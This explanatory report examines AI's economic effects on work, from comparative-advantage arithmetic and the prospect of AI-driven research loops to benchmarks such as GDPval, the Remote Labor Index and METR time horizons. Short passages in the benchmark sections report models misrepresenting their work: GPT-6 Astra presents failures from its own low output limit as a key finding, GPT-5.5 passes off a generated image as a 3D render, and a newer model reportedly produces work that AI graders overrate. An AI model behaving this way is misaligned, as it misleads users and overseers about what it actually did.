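| | Reports per hour | Drawings per hour | Reports given up for one drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| One person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Suppose there are ten chips and ten people, and customers want 20 drawings an hour and as many reports as they can get. If the chips do everything, two of them draw and the other eight write 800 reports an hour. If the people make the 20 drawings instead, all ten chips can write, producing 1,000 reports. The people add 200 reports an hour, or 20 each, even though each person is worse than a chip at both jobs.

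If a report sells for $1, an hour of a person's drawing is worth up to $20 to an employer. Restrepo's formula gives the same ceiling, because a chip earns $100 an hour and would need 12 minutes to make the two drawings a person makes in an hour. The person earns at least $1 an hour, which is what she would make writing reports. Her pay reaches $20 if customers want more drawings than people can produce, because chips then have to draw too and the cost of using them sets the price.

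If the number of chips then grows to 20 while customers want only 1,000 reports and 20 drawings, ten chips write, two draw and eight are idle. A person who draws frees a chip that nobody needs, so she saves her employer only the electricity it would have used, and her pay falls close to zero. Comparative advantage supports wages only while there is other valuable work for the chips to do.

Smith's answer is that it always will, because people will keep finding new uses for AI. The rise in chip rents during 2026 supports this. But pay could collapse even with every chip busy. If chips were so plentiful that an hour on one earned $10 instead of $100, the ceiling on her pay would be $2.

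Pay can also fall too low to live on while chips stay scarce. Suppose she needs $120 a day to live on, or $15 an hour over eight hours. She can earn that as long as a chip makes no more than 13 drawings an hour. If an upgrade raises a chip's output from 10 drawings an hour to 14, the most she can earn drops to $14.29 an hour. She still has a comparative advantage in drawing, and the economy still gains from her work, but she can't live on the pay. The same was true of horses. There was always some hauling at which a horse's disadvantage against a lorry was smallest, but that work didn't earn enough to cover the cost of feeding the horse.

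Employing her also costs more than her wage. Someone has to find her, brief her and fit her two drawings an hour into a process that otherwise runs at computer speed. If that takes $20 of management time an hour, it uses up the whole gain from employing her and leaves nothing for her wage.

The principle is sound, and people who say that AI will leave "nothing for humans to do" are usually ignoring it. But it implies only that some use for human work would remain, and most people want to know much more than that about their jobs.

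### Paying for a person

Even if an AI draws better than a human illustrator, some customers might pay for a drawing because a person made it. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind and a professor at the University of Chicago, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that value could move to a "relational sector" of goods and services that are worth more because a human took part. If AI makes most other things abundant, human involvement stays scarce because the number of humans is limited.

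Demand for work done specifically by humans already exists. Computers have played better chess than the world champion for decades, yet people still prefer to watch humans play. Diners pay for a chef they have heard of, and few mourners would want a machine to give the eulogy, however well it spoke. In other cases, people think a human ought to do the job, regardless of their own preferences. Many would object to an AI judge sentencing someone to prison, even if it had a better record than human judges.

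A small premium can be enough to keep a person in work. The AI picture of the fox cost the children's publisher $162, including checking and repairs, and the freelancer's cost $400. For a book with 16 pictures, the difference is $3,808, or 76 cents a copy over a print run of 5,000. Many parents might pay that for a book that a person drew, but the two files look alike, so parents would need some other way to know. For this reason, Catalini, Hui and Wu expect proof of origin to become valuable in its own right.

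Patel doubts that work valued for being done by a human could support a large part of the economy, because only humans care whether a human made their coffee. When a barista spends her wages, some of the money goes to other people's services and some to goods from automated factories. The factories buy from one another and have no reason to prefer human work, so he expects the human part of the economy to keep shrinking as a share of the whole.

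Whether Patel is right depends on what happens to the machine economy's profits. Suppose people spend half of everything they receive on one another's services, and the machine economy earns $1,000. If it pays all of this to its human owners, wages also settle at $1,000, because people then receive $2,000 and spend half of it on each other. Labour gets 50% of all income, even though half of what people spend goes to machines. If the machine economy pays out only $200 and reinvests the other $800 in more machines, wages settle at $200 and labour's share is one sixth. Money that leaves the human economy therefore does no harm if it comes back as dividends, but Patel's prediction holds if the machine economy reinvests most of it in more machines.

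Imas doesn't claim to know which it will be. He recalls that the economist David Ricardo, writing around 1820, first welcomed industrial machines and then feared they would leave everybody unemployed. Ricardo was right that machines would take the jobs he saw around him and that prices would fall. He didn't foresee that people would spend the savings on services and so create new jobs, or that in 2026 the share of prime-age adults in work would be second only to its level in 2000. Imas says this doesn't mean the same will happen again. The episode shows how badly economists forecast such things, and he complains that they still lack basic data on how people's spending would shift as prices fall.

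Tastes can also change. Hardly anyone would choose a human regardless of price, and some listeners may come to like music more because an AI made it. Moral objections last longer if they concern the process. Someone who wants a human judge because human judges explain their rulings better loses that reason once an AI explains them better, but someone who thinks that only a person may punish a person can still object.

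Even a firm rule that a human must decide protects fewer jobs than it seems to. A judge whose AI reads the files and drafts the rulings could decide ten times as many cases, so a court could obey the rule with a tenth of the judges. Recordings similarly reduce the need for performers, since one admired musician can reach millions of listeners. The safest jobs of this kind are those in which a worker serves one customer at a time, such as nursing, teaching and hairdressing. Pay in these jobs depends on what customers have to spend, and if most other wages had collapsed, the customers who could still pay well would mainly be the owners of the machines.

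## The view that parity in a few fields would be enough

An AI that could only write programs and do AI research would not replace nurses or hairdressers, and for a while it would not replace illustrators either. Some researchers think it would still lead quickly to broad parity, because a company could use it to build systems with the other skills.

### How the loop would work

In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought, a non-profit research organisation, puts the number of top researchers behind AI's biggest innovations in the "double digits". A company whose AI matched those researchers could run many copies of it.

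The copies would run experiments and look for better software, which here includes training methods and data as well as programs. Better software gets more out of the same chips, so the company could run more copies, or smarter ones, which would find further improvements. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* that AI could become far more capable this way on existing hardware, so slow chip production would not necessarily hold it back.

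The loop can produce broad parity only if progress speeds up a lot when research labour becomes cheap, the company has enough computing power to test the copies' ideas, and the gains help with work other than coding and research.

Davidson estimated the strength of this loop in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). He starts from the point at which an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. Progress would speed up far less, because researchers working side by side duplicate one another's efforts. On his median estimate, doubling the labour makes software improve only about 23% faster. At that rate, 900 times the labour would make it improve about 7.7 times as fast, close to his median guess of 8 for the initial speed-up.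 His range is 2 to 32.

After that, the pace depends on the returns to research, r, the number of times software doubles when the company doubles all the research it has ever done. Doubling the software lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. In the model, each doubling of software multiplies the speed of progress by

2^(p × (1 − 1/r)),

where p is the number of times the pace doubles when labour doubles, about 0.3. If r is 1.2, Davidson's median, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. If r is 0.4, the bottom of his range, each takes 37% longer and the loop fizzles out.

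Davidson ran many simulations with different input values, holding the company's computing power fixed and assuming software would reach a limit after 6 to 16 years' worth of progress at recent rates. In the simulations, the chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year was about 60%, and the chance of more than ten was about 20%. For scale, OpenAI took three years to get from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to its reasoning model o3. Davidson calls his model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the exact numbers.

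### Computing power for experiments

Davidson's results depend on how easily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. He assumes a value of 1. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), think the value may well be lower, citing an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If researchers and chips matter equally today and 0.7 also holds for AI research, even an unlimited supply of researchers would speed it up only about fivefold, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish. With an elasticity of 1, the speedup would have no ceiling. Nobody has a good estimate for AI research itself.

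Anson Ho gives another reason to expect a shortage of chips to matter in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Some of the best ideas in AI help mainly in large training runs. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about a sixth of the computing power of an older design to reach the same result in one small experiment, and about a twenty-sixth in runs 30 times larger. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have trouble finding and using such ideas. But Ho also thinks software has been improving about tenfold a year, rather than the threefold assumed in earlier estimates of r, which makes a runaway loop more likely. Gains from better training data may also depend less on the size of the run. On balance, he considers a runaway loop less likely than he did before looking into it, but he does not rule it out.

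### How far the loop has closed

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) presents the argument as a month-by-month story. In the story, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, and AI surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task within about a year of fully automating coding. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Its dates roughly matched the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when the team started writing.

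The same team, the AI Futures Project, has since revised its forecasts several times. The forecasts centre on the Automated Coder, a milestone reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. By mid-2026, the project judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in the story. A pace of 75% would bring the Automated Coder in mid-2027.

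The team's preferred method extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimates that AI already makes coding twice as fast, that the gain over normal speed doubles every 5 months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to 20 times normal speed. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. This takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which points to the first half of 2028. If AI makes coding only 1.04 times as fast today, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation gives almost four years. The team also now forecasts slower progress after the Automated Coder, because a company has to train a new model before it benefits from most software improvements. All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

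OpenAI is deliberately trying to build AI that can do AI research. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), the company announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Its research staff were already using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of their own. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

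The intern still needs a lot of help. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI reported in November that by October agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. Pre-training researchers, who work on the first big stage of a model's training, named the ideas they considered central to GPT-6 Astra, and all of those ideas came from people. That had begun to change by GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, one researcher credited Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with key insights, and another said that his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

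METR provided the strongest outside evidence on 5 November, after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. More computing power for training did not explain the change, and METR saw no significant bottleneck ahead. Its best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* (recursive self-improvement). Anthropic blacked out most of the reasoning behind that figure. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, cited commercial sensitivity and the risk of giving others a roadmap for going faster, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

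Anthropic's staff also told METR that the company's strongest internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that is roughly right, a very large gain in labour has so far only doubled the pace of progress. That fits Davidson's assumption of steeply diminishing returns, but the doubled pace is still enough to bring each new model sooner than the last.

### Whether the gains carry over

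METR measured progress mainly with test scores, which cover the kinds of work that are easy to test. Davidson's model is similarly limited because it represents an AI's ability as a single number, how good the AI is at AI research, so it cannot show whether the AI also becomes a better teacher or salesman.

Robin Hanson doubts that parity in a few fields would be enough. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he asked readers in November 2026 to imagine a nation that trained its people mainly in mathematics and sold mathematical advice to the world. He argued that it would not get rich, because world demand for such advice is far too small to support a nation and mathematics does too little to raise productivity in other professions. He thinks an AI industry that excelled only at maths and coding would be in a similar position. Even if AI soon improved explosively in those fields, he would bet that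 it would take decades to greatly penetrate the world economy, because those improvements would not help it learn most other jobs much faster.

The point about demand is the weaker half of the analogy. An AI company would not need to sell its research, because it could use it to build other things to sell. A nation of mathematicians could likewise do very well if its mathematics kept leading to better factories. Hanson's case therefore rests on the spillovers, which depend on how intelligence works. He suspects that clever people mostly have better brain hardware for applying the skills everyone inherits, rather than a few general tricks for learning anything quickly. If so, an AI that mastered research would still have to learn the other jobs one by one.

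He also points out that the total pay of software engineers, their number times their wages, has not noticeably risen, as economists would expect if AI had made them much more productive. One reader replied that companies had not yet been through a yearly round of reviews and hiring plans since AI agents became obviously useful. Total pay could also stay flat or fall if AI replaces engineers instead of helping them, even while software output soars.

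Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, explains why other jobs might be harder for AI to learn than programming. The internet is full of code, which is the programmer's actual work, but for most other jobs it holds only advice and commentary. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Automated researchers in a data centre could not invent the missing records of deals closed or companies managed, and without those records they could not tell whether a new model had improved at such work. Reed thinks AI companies can get this data only by putting their models to work across the economy or by rebuilding parts of it themselves.

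This is a good argument against a loop that runs in isolation. But AI companies are not isolated. Ho estimates that ChatGPT alone probably reaches close to a billion people a week. A company could improve its models internally while its customers' work supplied the missing data. In that case, Reed's argument implies that skills would spread more slowly, at a speed that depends partly on whether customers agree to share what they know.

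### Research or broad automation

Erdil and Barnett accept that AI will eventually outdo people at nearly all valuable work, but they disagree about the route, starting with how much research contributes to growth. Labour productivity in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and they attribute only about 0.4 percentage points of that, roughly a fifth, to private and public research. Much of the rest came from investment in equipment and buildings, better management and learning on the job. They estimate that a given percentage increase in all labour adds about five times as much output as the same percentage increase in research. The larger gain would therefore come from automating ordinary work.

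By the same figures, though, research would still be the best use of the first AI workers, at least for society as a whole. Erdil and Barnett also calculate that the economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. If research has a fifth of the effect for a twentieth of the cost, an extra dollar spent on it adds roughly four times as much output. Erdil and Barnett would answer that most of that benefit goes to other firms, so the company paying for the AI has less reason to use it for research.

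They also argue that research needs broad skills. They judged that only 6 of the 14 tasks on an official list for medical scientists required abstract reasoning alone. The others involved work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or running long projects with other people. An AI that could do all of this could also do most office jobs, so they expect ordinary jobs to be automated before research is. This argument is convincing for medicine but much less so for AI research, which happens almost entirely on computers and is the only kind of research the loop requires.

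### What each side expects next

| | What AI automates first | What follows | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Coding, around 2027 or 2028, then AI research | AI that beats top experts at nearly all cognitive work, soon afterwards | AI companies stop needing human engineers, but progress does not speed up |
| Forethought | AI research | Probably more than three years' progress within one year | Progress slows whenever computing power stops growing |
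| Hanson | Maths and coding | Decades before AI greatly penetrates the economy | Soon after a jump in coding, AI becomes good at unrelated jobs |
| Erdil and Barnett | Ordinary work in many industries | Faster growth from broad automation, with research fully automated later | AI takes over research while most other jobs have hardly changed |

Hanson rejects the loop, as do Erdil and Barnett, but they expect opposite things to happen first. So far the order of events has gone against Erdil and Barnett. OpenAI's researchers have increased their use of coding agents faster than its other teams, and Hanson observes that AI is gaining little traction in most other jobs. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, a LessWrong post, makes a forecast in between, in which automation would reach teachers and fiction writers later than AI researchers but more abruptly, because the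 best engineers would first spend a year or two on AI skills that speed up research.

Measuring the pace of AI research more closely may not settle the matter. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that each side can fit new data to its own assumptions about how such research works. Another doubling of progress on coding and maths tests would fit Forethought's view and Hanson's equally well, since Hanson expects little to change elsewhere even if AI improves dramatically in those fields. It would be more telling if AI companies soon followed such a jump with a model that could handle work for which they had little data, such as keeping a picture book consistent through a year of changes to the story.

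## How parity across many kinds of work is tested, and how close the best models are

A good test of broad parity would use work that a client or employer needed, and would cover many occupations, since an average over a few easy ones proves little. Experts would compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. The test would also record the cost of the AI and of the professional, including the cost of checking their work.

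No test does all of this, but three come close enough to be useful. Their headline results seem to contradict one another. On GDPval, experts rated the best model's work as good as or better than a professional's in about 74% of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, the best model completed 41.3% of freelance projects to a professional's standard. On Epoch AI's Automation Reports, the two best models met 65% of the grading points, but Epoch's staff would have rejected or revised all of the work.

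### GDPval

OpenAI built GDPval to measure how well AI produces the documents that office workers write. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations that earn the most in total and consist mainly of computer work. The resulting 44 occupations, from lawyers and software developers to nurses and concierges, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

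Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, the professional's finished result, and usually some files to work from. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn notes and screenshots into a printed guide to handling reservations. For 220 of the tasks, another expert in the same occupation received the request and ranked two unlabelled results, one from the AI and one from the professional. Each comparison took over an hour. The graders could sometimes guess which was which, because OpenAI's models overused dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

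In the first round, in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate, at 47.6%. OpenAI's older GPT-4o had a win rate of 12.5%. By the time Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues presented *GDPval* at a 2026 conference, several models had passed 50% and the best had reached about 74%.

Patwardhan and colleagues treat 50% as parity, which is slightly generous to the AI because ties count in its favour. If 10% of comparisons were ties and an equally good AI won half of the rest, it would score 55%. A score of 74% is still well above that.

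Newer models probably score higher still, but the recent figures compare them with other models and don't show how often they beat professionals. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI now uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than its predecessor. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval and ranks models with Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, gives Claude Opus 5 a rating of 1861.

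Results varied considerably by occupation. Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the professionals on much of the work of software developers and editors, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, and graders usually preferred both its software and GPT-5's to the human developers'. GDPval's 44 occupations also include film and video editors, producers and directors, though the Remote Labor Index shows in more detail how AI fails at video. GDPval leaves out illustrators, chemists and biologists, so even a perfect score would not be direct evidence about those fields.

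Work that loses a comparison on GDPval is often still acceptable. When other experts re-examined the documents on which GPT-5 had lost, they rated just under half acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and 29% bad or catastrophic. They preferred GPT-5's version in the other 23% of cases. Two experts judging the same pair of documents agreed only 71% of the time.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated what using AI would save. A professional's work on one of the 220 tasks takes 404 minutes on average and costs $361, and checking the AI's version takes 109 minutes and costs $86. If the professional redoes everything that falls short, the expected cost per task is

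cost of running the model + cost of checking + (1 − w) × cost of the professional's work,

where w is the model's win rate. GPT-5 cost less than a dollar a task to run and had a win rate of 39%, so the total is about $307, a saving of only 15%. At 74% the same formula gives about $180, half the professional's cost, and nearly half of that $180 pays for checking. The estimate is harsh on AI in one way, because many of the losing documents were good enough to use. It is also too kind, because it leaves out the cost of disasters, and the experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing documents catastrophic.

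### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built a test from jobs that freelancers had already been paid to do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) describes how they recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, bought samples of their past work and added a few dozen projects from elsewhere. After they discarded unsuitable projects, 240 remained, in fields including architecture, product design, video, game development and data analysis. The professionals had charged $143,991 in total, with a median of $200 per project, and had spent an average of 29 hours on each.

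The AI gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the whole job. Three graders compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote. The AI succeeds if its work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's did and a reasonable client would accept it. Graders know which version is the freelancer's. They agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement is easier when nearly all the AI's work fails, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to drop as AI improves.

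They had first tried a detailed checklist for each project. It didn't work well for jobs such as design, where a piece could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. These were mostly cheap projects, for which freelancers had earned $1,720, about 1.2% of the total paid for all projects. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a rate of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By 10 November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, or 99 projects, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report. Claude Opus 5.5 followed at 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

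Some of the improvement up to July came from better working conditions for the agents. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports a budget of $30 per project for the original tests. In July, agents had $50 per project ($150 for Fable 5), up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised each draft and sent it back for changes. The latest jump seems to come more from the model itself, because Claude Fable 5.1 scored only 17.9% on the same November leaderboard.

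The first successes were mostly in sound and images. Agents matched the freelancers at making sound effects for a retro video game, separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and designing logos and advertisements. They also did well at writing reports, collecting data from websites, and coding interactive charts.

The agents did badly at video, architecture and 3D design. One delivered eight seconds of video when the client had ordered eight minutes, and others drew houses whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Graders found poor quality in 45.6% of the work, missing parts in 35.7%, damaged or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. Some work had several of these faults.

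Those shares date from 2025, but similar, milder problems remained in July. When asked to make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company from a recorded voiceover, Fable 5 produced smoother animation that matched the sound better than older models' work. Its redesign of an engagement ring also came much closer to professional work than theirs had, but the prongs holding the stone looked crude up close. The Center for AI Safety judged that a client would have rejected both, along with Fable 5's plans for a bathroom. Transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game were still out of reach in July.

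Even with an automation rate of 41.3%, a client might save nothing by trying AI first. Suppose the client does so on a $200 project, pays $60 for an hour of checking, and hires a freelancer whenever the AI fails. Checking and the freelancer's expected fee come to about $177, so the client saves money only if the AI costs less than $23. On a project at the average price of $633, the client would save about $50 even if the AI cost $150. Savings grow quickly as the success rate rises, and they would be larger if clients could tell in advance which projects AI would get right.

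### Epoch AI's Automation Reports

The research organisation Epoch AI tests models on work its own staff do regularly. The idea came from Anson Ho, who tried to hand three of his tasks to AI in February 2026. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes his attempts. The AI built an interactive model of the economy that looked convincing but gave wrong results. It also wrote an article that, even after about 40 comments from Ho, had so many small errors that he would rather have started again. The third task was copying a finished article into a newsletter. OpenAI's browser agent copied the main text but invented the footnotes.

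*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) turned this into a regular test with five categories of work, including graphic design and planning research. Graders mark the AI's work against a checklist of what Epoch would expect from an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two in its title, met the employee standard.

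The 65% doesn't mean that AI could save 65% of the staff's time, because the remaining points may be the hard ones. Models did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to use judgement or pick up a style from examples. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's charts but still put far too much into the charts it made. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which 22% of the runs produced no answer because it had set the tested models' output limit too low. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A manager who saw only a polished write-up could easily have believed that finding.

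The test can hide progress when staff remove tasks that AI has mastered. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task after Fable 5.1 began producing an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If such removals continue, the average could stay near 65% while AI takes over more of the staff's work.

### Why the results disagree

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Automation Reports |
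|---|---|---|---|
| Work | A defined document or file, about 7 hours for a professional | A whole commission, about 29 hours on average | Regular tasks at one research organisation |
| What graders decide | Which result is better | Whether the AI's work is acceptable and at least as good as the freelancer's | How many checklist points the AI's work meets |
| Credit for nearly succeeding | None in a single comparison, but a usable document can lose | None | Yes |
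| Latest result | About 74% (2026) | 41.3% (November 2026) | 65% (October 2026), with no model up to standard in November |

GPT-5's win rate on GDPval was 39%, while its automation rate on the Remote Labor Index, measured at about the same time, was 1.7%. A stricter pass mark can't explain most of that gap. At most about 18% of GPT-5's GDPval documents were unfit for use (29% of the 61% or fewer that lost), so more than 80% would have passed if graders had asked only whether the work was acceptable.

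The difference therefore lies mainly in the kind of work. A GDPval request usually gives the AI everything it needs and calls for one or two files. Many freelance projects require several files in different formats that have to agree with one another, and the AI has to look at or listen to its own results to notice mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents that could not check their work this way. Project length seems to matter much less, since the success rate on the index doesn't fall for projects that take humans more hours.

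The scoring rule matters more when comparing the index with Epoch's reports. Suppose a job has 20 requirements, an AI meets each one 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. It would earn 95% of the points on average but meet every requirement in only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of its jobs. Real errors tend to cluster, which makes the gap smaller, but it can still be very large. Artificial Analysis built a test from projects that would take people weeks, with the relevant facts hidden among thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of tasks.

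The right scoring rule depends on who has to correct the flaws. An editor who can fix a weak paragraph in five minutes gets value from a report that is 90% right, so partial credit suits that case. A client who wants a finished building plan gets little from one with a wall in the wrong place, so all-or-nothing scoring is more appropriate.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also slightly overstate how well people typically perform. Both compare the AI with work that a professional finished and reviewers checked before including it. This leaves out freelancers who missed the deadline or delivered something unusable, though real clients encounter them. An AI with an automation rate of 41.3% is therefore somewhat closer to the typical freelancer than it appears.

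### Automated judges

Human grading is slow and expensive, so researchers would like AI to do it. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to imitate their human graders on GDPval. The model agreed with a human expert 66% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 71% of the time. The researchers do not consider the model a full substitute for human graders.

The Center for AI Safety tried the same thing on the Remote Labor Index and found a much larger problem. Its researchers built a judge that opened both versions of a project in the appropriate programs and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. They adjusted the judge's strictness until its combined acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human graders' rate of 3.3%. Then they used it on two models it had never assessed.

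| Model | Human graders | Automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | About 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | About 2.3 times |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it might be useful for tracking which is ahead, but its absolute figures were useless. Judging a 3D project requires opening it in specialist software and inspecting it from several sides, and the judge was weak at the same skills the AI workers lacked. In the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, untextured 3D model with an attractive picture that came from an image generator, not from rendering the model. Anyone who opened the 3D model would have seen that the picture was fake, but a judge that handles such software badly may never manage to open it.

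Newer models may also be getting better at producing work that automated judges overrate. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a blog review of GPT-6.2 Astra, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it fits the Center for AI Safety's results, in which the judge was accurate on older models and far too generous to newer ones. If the tendency grows with each generation, a judge calibrated on last year's models will overstate the progress of the newest ones. Scores on the Remote Labor Index deserve more trust because people still do the grading.

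### Work that the tests leave out

Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that depend on talking to other people, on proprietary software or on knowledge nobody has written down. Mazeika and colleagues left out tutoring because it involves a client, and project management because it involves a team. They also left out search-engine optimisation because its results take months to appear, local photography because someone has to be there, and back-end programming because their grading software couldn't display it. They acknowledge that an AI with a perfect score could still do worse than people at the excluded kinds of work. Epoch's tasks require a model to find more of the context itself, but they come from one small organisation that does research on AI.

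GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the GDPval requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure or how to format the result. This was mainly because it struggled to work out what it needed to know. Employees get many assignments with such details missing, and they fill the gaps by asking a colleague or remembering what the client disliked last time.

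Tests like these could measure how well an AI does the children's illustrator's drawing and file preparation, but not how well it handles her revisions or her talks with the art director. Even if an AI scored 100% on all three tests, we wouldn't know whether it could revise the fox's coat when the author asked for a third change.

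## Programming

AI is closest to parity with humans in programming, as the GDPval results for software suggested. Automatic tests make it easy to train AI on programming and to catch many of its mistakes. AI is less reliable at the parts of the job that have no such tests, such as deciding what to build.

### How time horizons work

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the best-known measure of AI's programming ability, the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

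METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. A task's length is usually the average time of those who finish it. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate against human time and reads off the point where the curve crosses 50%. The curve has the form

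odds of success = (time horizon ÷ human time)^k,

where k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If the horizon is 4 hours and k is 1, the odds on a one-hour task are 4 to 1, or 80%. On a 16-hour task they are 1 to 4, or 20%. This model's 80% time horizon is therefore one hour.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an agent can work alone, as is often assumed. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The 12 hours that a Chinese news site gave for GPT-6 Astra is therefore probably how long the task would take a person. A 50% success rate can combine tasks that an agent always completes with tasks that it always fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another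 third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could tell these groups apart would get much more out of GPT-5 than a 50% success rate suggests.

### The newest figures and their limits

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 5 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because METR had too few tasks hard enough for the model. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

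Estimates for later models have relied on extrapolation. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours used Anthropic's index of test scores to estimate that the strongest available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That fits the earlier trend of horizons doubling about every four months, which would take Opus 4.5's 5 hours to 40 in a year.

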